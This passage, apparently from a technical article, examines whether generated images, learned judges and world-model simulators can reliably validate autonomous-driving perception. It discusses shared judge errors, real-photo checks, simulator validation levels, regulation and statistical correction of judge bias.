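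Using a different kind of judge may not make the errors independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the verdicts from three ordinary language-model judges matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. Part of this agreement could reflect a difference in standards, because these judges tended to give lower ratings than people did. Still, a tester who used one kind of judge to check the other would have caught few of those errors.

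### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

With three or more judges, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the judges are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves this in general.

Suppose a detector fails on 100 images and three judges check its answers. Each judge overlooks ten failures, and any two judges overlook four of the same failures. Both patterns in the table fit this description.

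| Number of failures | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked by all three judges | 4 | 0 |
| Overlooked by exactly two | 0 | 12 |
| Overlooked by exactly one | 18 | 6 |
| Overlooked by none | 78 | 82 |

The pairwise correlation is 0.33 in both patterns, so n_eff is 1.8 in both. If the test records a failure whenever at least one judge objects, it misses four failures under pattern A and none under pattern B. If it follows the majority, it misses four under pattern A and twelve under pattern B. Acting on any single objection is therefore the better rule for finding failures, though it produces more false alarms. How much it helps depends on the pattern, which cannot be determined from the average correlation.

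Pattern A is the more worrying one for a safety test because further judges may not help. Suppose that all judges overlook a share π of the failures together, and that each judge independently overlooks a share α of the rest. The chance that m judges all overlook a failure is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

If all judges miss the same 4% of failures (π) and each independently misses 6% of the rest (α), one judge overlooks 9.8% of failures and three judges together overlook 4.02%. Ten judges still overlook 4.00%. If the shared 4% consists of overturned lorries, a panel of any size will miss them all.

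The judges' disagreements also cannot show how large π is. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a version of this for judges that give numerical scores. If all the scores are too high by the same amount, they are identical to the scores that accurate judges would give to a better answer. Similarly, if every judge of a picture mistakes the pale trailer roof for road, they all report a clear lane, just as they would if the lane were clear. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the panel.

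## Whether failures on generated images occur on real ones

Real photographs are the most direct source of information from outside the pipeline. If a classifier fails on generated pictures of a scene and also fails on photographs of it, the fault is real, however much the generator, validator and judge have in common. Researchers have run this check in several ways, and their results are the best evidence against the charge that such testing is circular.

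### An orange minivan in the snow

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, looked for unusual kinds of minivan that five ImageNet classifiers misclassified. They varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible descriptions. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three of the five properties appeared at least once. They generated 16 images for each description with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then ranked the descriptions by the median probability that a classifier assigned to a particular wrong class.

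One description was of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of these pictures as snowploughs. ViT-B/16, a newer one, did so for 30% of 1,000 pictures, although it still recognised the minivan when only one property changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs in the training photographs are often orange and surrounded by snow, and that a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough blade.

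They then searched the web collection LAION-5B for photographs of orange minivans in snowy forests and selected 16 by hand. The classifiers they checked each labelled between six and eight of the 16 as snowploughs. Few testers would have thought to collect such photographs, but some were easy to find once the generated pictures had revealed the weakness.

### Why a clean result is harder to trust

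Confirming the failure on photographs didn't require any part of the pipeline to be reliable. If Stable Diffusion had drawn pickup trucks for half the prompts, the photographs would still have shown that the classifiers confuse minivans with snowploughs. An unreliable pipeline produces more false reports, which wastes reviewers' time but doesn't hide anything.

A clean result offers no such check. "No failures on orange minivans" is good news only if the generator drew them, the validator kept them and the judge would have recognised a wrong answer. The classifier must also respond to generated minivans much as it does to real ones. This adds a factor *t* to the earlier product, the chance that the model fails on a generated image of a hazard that it fails on in reality:

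r × a × t × j

In Metzen and colleagues' experiment, *t* was very small for ConvNeXt-B, the most robust of the classifiers on these pictures. It mistook only 1% of the generated minivans for snowploughs, but six of the 16 real ones. A tester who tried 16 generated pictures would see no such mistake about 85% of the time, and could therefore easily have cleared this network. Sixteen hand-picked photographs can't establish its true error rate, and they may have been unusually difficult, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 38%.

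Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these two kinds of error false alarms and false confidence. A simulator gives false alarms when its flaws cause failures that would not occur in reality, and false confidence when it is easier than reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one source of false alarms. In its software-only simulation, the camera input differed substantially from real input, which contributed to driving failures.

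Testing another model on the same generated images is easier than finding real photographs, but it is a weaker check. Metzen and colleagues point out that ConvNeXt-B recognised nearly all the generated minivans, which suggests that the images did show minivans. This makes it less likely that another model's failures on them were false alarms caused by images that didn't show the intended object. *ImageNet-D* (2024) reports that diffusion images chosen because they fooled several models also fooled new ones, about as often as real photographs chosen in the same way did. However, the models might all have been reacting to some oddity of generated images that no camera produces.

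One correctly classified photograph doesn't disprove a reported failure. If a classifier misclassifies a quarter of photographs of real orange minivans, it will still classify three out of three correctly about 42% of the time. For some hazards, a tester may find no photographs, which leaves the reported failure unconfirmed.

### Rankings, error rates and individual scenes

A comparison of tests on generated and real images may show that both tests rank models in the same order, that a model has the same average error rate on both, or that it fails on the same scenes in both. One of these can be true when another is not.

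Suppose a tester has 1,000 real scenes and a generated copy of each. A detector fails on 50 of the real scenes, including all ten that contain an overturned lorry and 40 that show fog. It also fails on 50 of the generated scenes, but these all show fog, and it detects the lorry in all ten generated copies. A second detector fails on 100 scenes in each set. The generated test ranks the two detectors correctly and gives the correct error rate for both, but it does not show that the first detector misses every overturned lorry in the real scenes.

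Only a comparison of individual scenes would have exposed this. Even if the scenes closely matched visually, the detector's outputs could still differ. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies, of which only 61 combined measures from more than one of four relevant areas: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

### Forty segmenters in bad weather

The best evidence on rankings comes from *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023). They collected 40 segmenters trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. They trained ControlNet, an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the same training photographs to generate street images that match a given map of object classes. The maps came from other Cityscapes photographs and also supplied the expected labels. They prompted the generator for scenes at night, in rain, snow or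 fog, or in India.

For each class, a segmenter's score is the area where its prediction P overlaps the true region T, divided by the area the two cover together:

IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

Loiseau and colleagues averaged this over the classes, then correlated the 40 models' scores on generated images with their scores on real photographs of the same conditions. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. SDXL, in the third column, is a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The last three columns give correlations for individual classes.

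| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Person | Rider | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

These results count strongly against a simple version of the circularity objection. ControlNet and all 40 segmenters were trained on the same street photographs, yet performance on the generated images predicted which segmenters would do well in conditions those photographs lacked. Stable Diffusion had probably learned to depict snow and darkness from its earlier training on web images.

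The generated images were most useful where conditions differed most from the training data. For night scenes, scores on generated images had more than twice the correlation with real results that scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs had. For fog, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 brought no gain, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78 for the ordinary photographs. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable estimate.

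Error rates on real and generated images can differ even when the correlation is high. If the generated images were easier and raised every model's score by 20 points, the correlation would stay the same. The experiment also didn't compare individual scenes, because the real snow photographs show different streets from the generated ones.

The class results also show that an average can hide a poor result for one class. For India, the overall correlation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.71, but for bicycles it was slightly negative. Loiseau and colleagues link this to how rarely bicycles occur in that condition. The same problem would affect any rare hazard.

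In a second experiment, they painted 42 kinds of unexpected object, such as bathtubs and zebras, into street photographs. The segmenters' uncertainty about these objects had a correlation of 0.94 with their uncertainty about real unexpected objects on roads. For standard measures of how well a model detects such objects, the correlation was around 0.8 with 656 hand-selected pictures and somewhat weaker with all 23,040.

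To check whether the segmenters were reacting to traces of the editing, Loiseau and colleagues painted ordinary cars into the images. The segmenters responded to these much as they did to real cars, so the uncertainty came mainly from the unfamiliar objects.

### Average error rates

Evidence that generated images give the right error rate is weaker. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats with four current generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, using a VLM's caption of each photograph as the prompt. For classifiers trained only on generated images, the error on generated images indicated the size of the error on real ones only "directionally". This result may not carry over to a detector trained on photographs. Neural networks could also easily tell the generated images from the real ones, so a model might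 treat the two differently.

Synthetic images can be harder or easier for a model than real ones. In *What's in Common?* (2025), a test of multimodal models, they were generally harder, perhaps because they included unusual backgrounds, such as green marble, and objects of unusual relative size. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues report that detectors scored slightly higher on SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, than on the real photographs of BDD100K. The detectors' performance fell in similar ways on both datasets as conditions changed, but it was best in clear weather on SHIFT and under overcast skies on BDD100K. A tester therefore can't correct a synthetic error rate by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

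### Paired images and safety-relevant errors

Comparing individual scenes requires a definition of when a generated image matches a real one. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) distinguish four kinds of match: similar pixels, similar internal features in the model, similar model outputs, and model outputs that raise the same safety concerns. They call the last kind safety-aware fidelity. Under this definition, the generator can draw a car 200 metres away badly, as long as the model detects or misses the same nearby cars in both images.

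Write R(s) for all real images that fit a scene description s, and f(x) for the model's output on image x. Let S keep only the parts of that output that matter for safety. A generated image x then has safety-aware fidelity if

S(f(x)) = S(f(y)) for at least one real image y in R(s).

"At least one" makes this a weak requirement. If a detector misses 99 of 100 real overturned lorries but detects a generated one, the generated image still qualifies because the detector detected one real lorry. The definition therefore can't support the strong guarantee that Cheng and colleagues hope to draw from a clean test.

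Their experiment was stricter because it compared each generated image with the photograph it was made from. They made three altered versions of each of 90 photographs from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. One version resembled images from the driving simulator Carla, and ControlNet produced the other two from the photograph's outlines and from its depth map. They then counted the objects that a detector found in either the photograph or the altered version but missed in the other, ignoring small objects as too distant to matter.

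They then tried to reduce this count by adjusting the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the generated images. Each setting ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, which gives 125 combinations. The table shows the number of inconsistent detections under the best and worst combinations.

| Detector | Carla style: best / worst | Outlines: best / worst | Depth: best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 / 123 | 216 / 231 | 230 / 240 |
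| Faster R-CNN | 215 / 244 | 475 / 512 | 592 / 610 |
| SSD300 | 105 / 130 | 107 / 117 | 240 / 256 |

The best combination had 3% to 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst. The gain over unadjusted images can't be larger than that, because the unadjusted setting is one of the 125. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a better correlation between errors on synthetic and real images, but they report counts and no correlation coefficient. They also chose and evaluated the settings on the same 90 pairs, so the gain on new scenes could be smaller. The best settings differed between detectors, so a tester would have to repeat the tuning for each model.

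The choice of generator mattered more than the tuning. For SSD300, the worst setting for the outline images gave fewer than half as many inconsistencies as the best setting for the depth images. The totals also combine objects missed only in the photograph, which are failures that tests on generated images would not reveal, with objects missed only in the generated image, which are false alarms.

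Cheng and colleagues also tried to recreate photographs by having ChatGPT describe them and DALL-E 3 draw scenes from the descriptions. They could not control the number and positions of the vehicles precisely enough to compare individual objects, so they compared the rates at which detectors missed nearby objects. A tester who generates overturned lorries from prompts would face the same difficulty.

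### Rendered scenes rebuilt in a car

Sorokin and Friedl matched scenes in the other direction, rebuilding 53 of their rendered car interiors in a real vehicle with three volunteers, a baby doll and ordinary objects. The renderings came from both passed and failed tests, and rebuilding them took up to six hours. Three people who had not worked on the method judged that all 53 reconstructions showed the same scene as the originals.

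The system under test was the lighter of two BMW prototypes. For each image, it answered each question about 12 features, such as the seat belt and the luggage, three times, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer. They counted a feature as agreeing if the system was right on both images or wrong on both. The agreement rate was 89%.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that failures carry over. As when comparing two models, some agreement arises by chance. If a system labelled 94% of features correctly in each setting, its results would agree 89% of the time even if its errors in the two settings were unrelated. A tester would learn more from the share of errors on rendered images that recurred in the car, which can't be determined from an overall agreement rate.

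The rate also counts features rather than scenes. With 12 features in each of 53 scenes, 11% disagreement is about 70 features. These could all be in six scenes, or every scene could contain at least one. The second case would be much worse for a test that fails a scene whenever any feature is wrong.

Some of the disagreement may not come from the rendering. When the researchers repeated identical inputs, the system's answers were only a little over 90% consistent, although taking the most frequent of three answers should reduce this effect. The answers were most stable for emotion, gender and the presence of a phone, with 2% disagreement. The system often misclassified luggage partly hidden behind the seats and a black belt on a black shirt. Restyling the rendered images to look more like photographs raised agreement by 2.6%.

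The 89% doesn't apply directly to learned generators, because a rendering engine produced the images. Sorokin and Friedl tried diffusion-based editing and image models such as Nano Banana, but left them out because they sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera. Their scenes were also limited to things they could safely arrange in a parked car.

### The same answer from different evidence

Even when a model gives the same answer on a real scene and its generated copy, it may have relied on different parts of the two images. For example, a steering network might use the lane markings in the photograph but an artefact in the sky in the generated version. Its correct answer on the generated image would then be weak evidence that it will steer correctly on other real roads.

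Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measured this for a steering network and two segmenters. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The size of the change at each point gives a map M of the evidence on which the output depends. They divided each map into N cells and compared the real and generated versions:

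distance = (1/N) Σ (M_real,i − M_gen,i)²

The test used KITTI scenes with exact virtual copies and ten ControlNet generators. Similarity between images or outputs had at most a weak and inconsistent rank correlation with similarity between maps. When the researchers planted a known difference in the evidence as a check, it showed up in the maps but not in the outputs.

Such maps are noisy and depend on the search settings, so Safaei and colleagues offer them as a diagnostic aid, not as proof of safety. Using the maps to tune the generators brought no advantage in this benchmark. The results are still a reason for caution about assuming that agreement on one set of scenes will hold on another.

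### Hazards with no photographs to compare

All these comparisons need real images, so they cover only conditions that someone has already photographed or can stage. Loiseau and colleagues could calculate a correlation for snow because they had a real snow dataset. They also generated images of flooded streets and a burning building. A stronger segmenter visibly did better on these than weaker ones, but they had no real dataset to check the scores against.

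Testers have to assume that a correspondence measured under known conditions also holds under new ones. Cheng and colleagues state this assumption for their tuned settings. Fokkinga and colleagues found that simulation can approximate real performance, but that it is still hard to judge whether the simulation represents reality. They call for methods that don't depend on real datasets.

The assumption is probably least safe for rare hazards. Snowy streets are common in web photographs, which helps a generator draw them and gives researchers real images for comparison. Overturned milk lorries are rarely photographed, so generators and researchers both have few real images to work from. A correlation of 0.85 for snow may therefore overstate how well generated images of such a lorry would predict a detector's behaviour on the road.

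## Learned simulators that also deliver the verdict

Engineers run the whole driving system in a simulator to learn whether a perception mistake leads to a crash. Comparing single images doesn't show this, because a detector that misses an overturned lorry at 200 metres may still find it at 150, in time for the car to stop. Some simulators now generate everything the car's cameras see with a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene develops after an action.

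### A test in which the car acts

A simulated drive, or rollout, begins with a few camera frames, usually from a recording. The driving system, which researchers call a policy, responds with a steering angle and a speed. The world model uses this action to generate the next camera images, the policy responds to those, and the cycle continues for a set time. Engineers call this closed-loop testing because each of the policy's outputs affects its next input. At the end, a person, a fixed rule or another learned model decides whether the car drove safely.

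In a closed loop, the world model generates both the scene and the consequences of the detector's output. Suppose the detector misses a lorry and the car drives on at full speed. If the lorry then fades into the asphalt in the generated images, there is no collision, and even a perfect judge of the video would record a pass.

Driving world models do make errors of this kind. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) report in *ReSim* that models trained only on recordings of competent drivers tend to show safe but inaccurate outcomes for dangerous actions. Vista, an openly available driving model, did not follow a steering command that should have taken the car off the road.

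The ReSim model learned from about four million clips of web video, 85,000 clips of recorded driving and 88,000 clips from the conventional simulator CARLA. Some of the CARLA clips use random steering and speed, so the car can crash or leave the road. On recordings from Waymo cars, which ReSim had not trained on, adding the CARLA clips to its training reduced the mismatch between the commanded path and the generated one from 1.18 to 0.86. Real video scores 0.58. The commands in that test all came from ordinary driving. For dangerous commands, the evidence is a vote in which human viewers preferred ReSim's videos, both for realism and for how closely they followed the command.

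The verdict in ReSim also comes from a learned model. A small network on top of DINOv2 learned to predict CARLA's penalty score for collisions and other infractions, and it uses this to score the generated video. CARLA therefore supplies both the examples of dangerous driving and the standard for judging it. An accident type that CARLA doesn't represent, perhaps a car sliding on spilled milk, could be missing from both.

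### Waymo, XPeng and Xiaomi

The robotaxi company Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's actions. Published examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

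Waymo argues that most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own drives, whereas Genie 3's broader training covers situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Similarly, an image generator trained on web images can cover situations missing from a carmaker's archive. But Waymo does not say whether its driving system also learns from the recordings used to adapt the simulator, and its announcement includes no figures on how closely simulated outcomes match real ones.

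The overlap is easier to see at the Chinese carmaker XPeng. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a technical report by its world-model team, describes a simulator that generates video for seven cameras. The team built it by training Wan2.2, a general video model, on recorded driving. XPeng uses the simulator to evaluate its driving policy, to train that policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and to turn dashcam videos from the internet into training examples. These examples supplement the company's own recordings, so the policy and the simulator both appear to learn from XPeng's driving data, though not necessarily from the same clips.

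Before training, XPeng's engineers removed recordings with dirty lenses, strong colour casts or overexposure. This probably makes the generated video cleaner, but the simulator may not be able to reproduce low sun on a dirty lens, which a perception test should include.

XPeng checked the simulator against reality in two ways. It compared the path predicted from generated video with the path predicted from the corresponding real video. The average distance between the endpoints was 20.9% smaller with version 1.6 than with version 1.0. Reviewers also checked whether known failures of the policy recurred in simulation. Version 1.6 reproduced the failure more faithfully than version 1.0 in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4%, and less faithfully in 3.6%. Both results are relative to the older version. If version 1.0 reproduced only half of the failures, the 77.4% could include many cases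 in which a failing policy still passes in simulation.

Xiaomi, another Chinese carmaker, uses a broader mix of data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lists web video, public driving collections, robot recordings and footage from the company's own fleet. Collisions are rare in all of these, so Xiaomi's engineers added accidents from CARLA and two rendering engines. They also generated hazardous scenes with an open-source video generator and reviewed them by hand before training. The simulator therefore learns about accidents partly from another learned generator, including any physical errors the reviewers missed.

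Xiaomi uses its model to train driving policies, to evaluate them, and as part of a system that plans the car's actions. If engineers tested such a planner in a simulator built on the same model, the planner and the simulator could share learned weights as well as data.

Training a policy inside the simulator adds another source of circularity. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that a learned model improves decisions only when its developers manage its prediction errors. If obstacles tend to vanish at close range in the simulator, training may introduce a new fault by teaching the policy not to brake for them. The policy would still appear to drive well when tested in the same simulator.

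### The trust inversion

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that generative simulators reverse the usual relation between a simulator and the system it tests. In classical simulation, engineers write the sensor models and scenario logic and can check them against physics or recorded data. They then use the trusted simulator to judge an untrusted policy. A generative world model learns its version of the world from data, so engineers must show that it is reliable before they rely on its verdicts. Oefinger and colleagues call this reversal the trust inversion.

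Conventional simulators have also caused driving failures that would not occur on a road, because their camera input differs from a real camera's. But an engineer can test a conventional simulator's brakes separately from its camera. In a video world model, both exist only as patterns in the same generated images. If a lorry approaches too slowly, the error might be in the car's speed, the lorry's size or the perspective.

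The gap between a generative simulator and reality can be measured wherever real outcomes are available, and the proposal by Oefinger and colleagues depends on measuring it there. They nevertheless call the gap immeasurable, because no recording exists of an imagined future. This is too strong as a general claim, but it does apply to a crash with an overturned lorry that nobody has filmed.

### Actions missing from the logs

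A driving world model learns from logs the probability of the next observation, given the current one and an action:

p(o′ | o, a)

Here o is what the cameras show now, a is the action and o′ is what they show next. The logs contain only actions that the recorded drivers chose, so the model has to extrapolate for combinations of o and a that don't occur in the logs. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

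The gap is a particular problem for tests of perception. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 approaches to a blocked lane, and the driver braked or changed lanes every time. A car whose detector misses the obstruction continues at 100 kilometres an hour, which never happens in those logs. The perception failure that the test is meant to find therefore takes the simulator outside its data, even though the logs contain many examples of the scene.

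More logs of careful driving would not help, because even ten thousand approaches would contain almost no cars that drove straight into the obstacle. ReSim shows that random driving in CARLA supplies some of the missing examples, and web video used for training may include real crashes. Both sources involve other cars and cameras, so engineers still need to check that the simulated outcomes are right for the vehicle under test.

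A simulator's errors can also make a safe policy look dangerous. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) studied learned traffic simulators, which predict vehicle movements on a map without generating camera images. Such a simulator normally controls every vehicle, including the test car, but in this study the test car repeated its recorded drive instead. In one scene, the car stopped at a yellow light, as its real driver had done, and the simulated vehicle behind ran into it.

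Schofield and colleagues measured how often this loss of control made the simulated traffic less realistic. The realism score of the simulator TrafficBots V1.5 fell by more than 0.05 in 24.8% of 4,393 scenarios, and by more than 0.035 in 29.5%. These drops were substantial, since 0.05 is the difference between TrafficBots and the best model on a public leaderboard at the time. Vehicles that influenced the test car were affected more than those the leaderboard normally evaluates. Schofield and colleagues propose training the simulator with some vehicles outside its control, so that it learns to react to them.

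### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should pass in order before its verdicts count as safety evidence.

| Level | What the developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Nothing about the policy; the video looks plausible | Measures of visual quality and stability over time |
| L1: action-robust | The simulated world responds to the policy's actions | Different commands produce correspondingly different rollouts |
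| L2: envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time | A check against real behaviour, a limit on drift, and a mechanism that detects and refuses unfamiliar inputs |
| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell a simulator failure from a policy failure | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for assigning the cause |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality, within the stated conditions | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

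A model can pass L1 and still be wrong about physics. If harder braking always shortens the stopping distance, the simulator responds to the action, but every distance could be 20 metres too short. L2 is the first level that requires agreement with the real world.

Like the validators that discard unfamiliar images, the refusal mechanism at L2 may exclude an overturned lorry. A refusal is better than a false pass because the record shows that the hazard remains untested. One method Oefinger and colleagues suggest is to run several models and refuse a verdict when the models disagree, but this would miss errors they share.

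Only L4 is based on real outcomes. Even there, the overall correlation can be high when results on a rare hazard are poor, as with the segmenters in bad weather. The evidence would therefore need to cover that hazard, or at least hazards that engineers have good reason to consider similar.

### Vista and Epona on the lower levels

To test the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues evaluated Vista, from 2024, and Epona, an open model from 2025. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, divided equally among eight manoeuvres such as turning, accelerating and stopping. Each clip came with a commanded path. A learned estimator recovered the manoeuvre and the path from the generated video.

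The L0 measures are three Fréchet distances between generated and real clips. FVD uses a standard video network, CD-FVD uses a network that responds more to faults in motion, and FTD compares the car's trajectories.

| Level | Measure | Better value | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | FVD | Lower | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L0 | CD-FVD | Lower | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| L0 | FTD | Lower | 2.72 | 2.59 |
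| L1 | Rollouts with the commanded manoeuvre | Higher | 33% | 54% |
| L1 | Average distance from the commanded path | Lower | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| L1 | Rollouts ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | Higher | 8% | 28% |
| L2 | Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m | Higher | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |
| L2 | Growth of the error | Lower | 1.06 m/s | 0.53 m/s |

Vista scored better on visual quality, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Both did better than chance, which would produce the commanded manoeuvre in 12.5% of rollouts. A developer who chose the simulator with the more realistic video would have picked Vista, although its car followed the policy's commands much less often than Epona's.

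The 1.8-metre limit is half the width of an American traffic lane. A car braking from 100 kilometres an hour at 7 metres per second squared takes about four seconds to stop, which is longer than the limit allows for either model. Both models also performed poorly on starting and stopping. An emergency stop in front of an overturned lorry would therefore be among the worst tests to run in either.

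Oefinger and colleagues caution that a single pair of models can show that visual quality and obedience to commands sometimes diverge, but not how often. The models differ in design, training data and size, so the cause of the divergence is unknown. The videos also came from different sources: Vista's were released by an existing benchmark, while the researchers generated Epona's through their own adapter. The estimator's error averages 0.77 metres on real clips, so differences of about that size mean little.

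The L2 figures cover only part of that level. They measure how long the generated car follows the command, but the researchers did not check its motion against real vehicle dynamics or test any mechanism for refusing unfamiliar inputs. They did not attempt L3 or L4, which require real failure data or real outcomes, and they leave open whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order. Vista and Epona are small research models by current standards, so their numbers are not estimates for Waymo's or XPeng's simulator. XPeng reports rollouts of more than 30 seconds, but the length of a video does not establish how long the simulated car keeps to its commanded path.

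### What the rules on simulation ask for

Engineers in safety-critical fields have long used a procedure called verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) for simulators. Verification checks that a simulator does what its designers specified. Validation checks that it represents reality well enough for a stated purpose, and accreditation is the formal decision to accept it for that purpose. A world model is hard to verify because nobody has written a specification of how a generated lorry should look as it slides.

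ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, has a separate procedure for software tools. Developers assess whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. If it could, they estimate how likely other steps are to catch the fault. The less likely this is, the higher the required tool confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3, and the more developers must do to qualify the tool. A simulator that passes a dangerous policy leaves an error undetected, so it would probably belong in TCL3 if no independent test covers the same hazard. Validation is one way to qualify such a simulator, but it requires known correct outcomes to compare with the simulator's.

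The rules for automated vehicles address simulation more directly. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for driverless systems. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. One of the resulting texts, a draft UN Regulation on the approval of automated driving systems, was still going through formal adoption that summer. Under a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless objections prevent it.

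A credibility assessment in the UN framework covers what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces reference data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the intended test. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex on credibility assessment. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has written technical guidance on assessing virtual testing toolchains.

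A June 2026 proposal that comes close to part of L2 would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An engineer can list what the designers of a conventional simulator included, but the limits of a world model depend on its training data. A manufacturer that builds on a general video model may not know in detail what that data contained.

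A general duty to show that virtual tools are credible would seem to cover generative simulators, but it doesn't specify what evidence is enough. Oefinger and colleagues found no existing procedure adapted to these simulators. GlobalAutoRegs reports that even for virtual testing in general, the working groups had yet to agree on credibility levels and on how to handle uncertainties and safety margins. The groups plan to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027.

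### Simulators rebuilt from recordings

A developer can avoid much of the problem by reconstructing recorded drives in simulation. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a recorded street as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. Another, the neural radiance field (NeRF), trains a network to return the colour and density at any point. Both can render the street from camera positions not in the recording.

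Engineers can check such a simulator directly by withholding every tenth frame when they build the scene, rendering the missing views and comparing them with the real frames. Oefinger and colleagues accept this reply and direct their criticism at fully generative models. They think rebuilt scenes differ from real ones mainly in appearance, which engineers can partly measure against the source recording.

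The check works best near the recorded route. Waymo points out that the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from it, because the original cameras never recorded the surfaces that come into view. If a test driver had stopped behind an overturned lorry, a rebuilt scene could show what the cameras would have recorded if the car had approached faster in the same lane. The scene would be less reliable if the car swerved onto the verge, and it could not show the damage from a collision.

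Simulating other road users is a second difficulty. If they repeat their recorded movements, a driver who originally stopped behind the test car will stop at the same place even if the test car now stops earlier, and may drive into it. A learned traffic model can make other road users react to the test car, but TrafficBots V1.5 shows that their reactions may be wrong.

XPeng and Xiaomi combine the two approaches. In one version of XPeng's simulator, a scene rebuilt from a recording guides the generated buildings and road surface, while the world model generates the moving traffic and fills in whatever the recording did not cover. Engineers can check the static parts against the recording, but not the behaviour of a vehicle that wasn't in it.

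A rebuilt scene also needs a recording of the hazard, so it cannot replace a generator for an accident that nobody has filmed. When a recording exists, it can provide measurements as well as realistic images. If lidar measured the lorry's position, a program can calculate whether the simulated car would have hit it, so the verdict on the collision no longer depends on what a learned model draws at the moment of impact.

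## Checking the judge with trusted labels, rules and other sensors

Testers can use a measured position to determine whether a simulated car hit a lorry, but they need another way to decide how far to trust a learned judge's verdicts on 100,000 generated pictures. Having people label every picture would make the judge unnecessary. Instead, people can label a small random selection, called the trusted sample, which testers use to estimate how far the judge's errors have shifted the result.

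### Correcting the judge's failure rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. Suppose N images have only the judge's verdict, and n others have both a verdict and a trusted label. Write g = 1 if the judge records a failure on an image and g = 0 if it records a pass, and let y be the same according to the trusted label. The corrected failure rate is

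(1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − gⱼ)

The first term is the judge's average over the N images. The second is the average difference between label and judge in the trusted sample, which cancels the judge's bias. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Its variance is

Var(g)/N + Var(y − g)/n

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance to either side.

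Suppose the judge reports failures on 1.0% of 100,000 images. People then label 1,000 others, drawn at random from the same pool, and find that the judge missed eight failures and raised two false alarms. The judge undercounted by six in 1,000, so the corrected rate is 1.0% + 0.6% = 1.6%.

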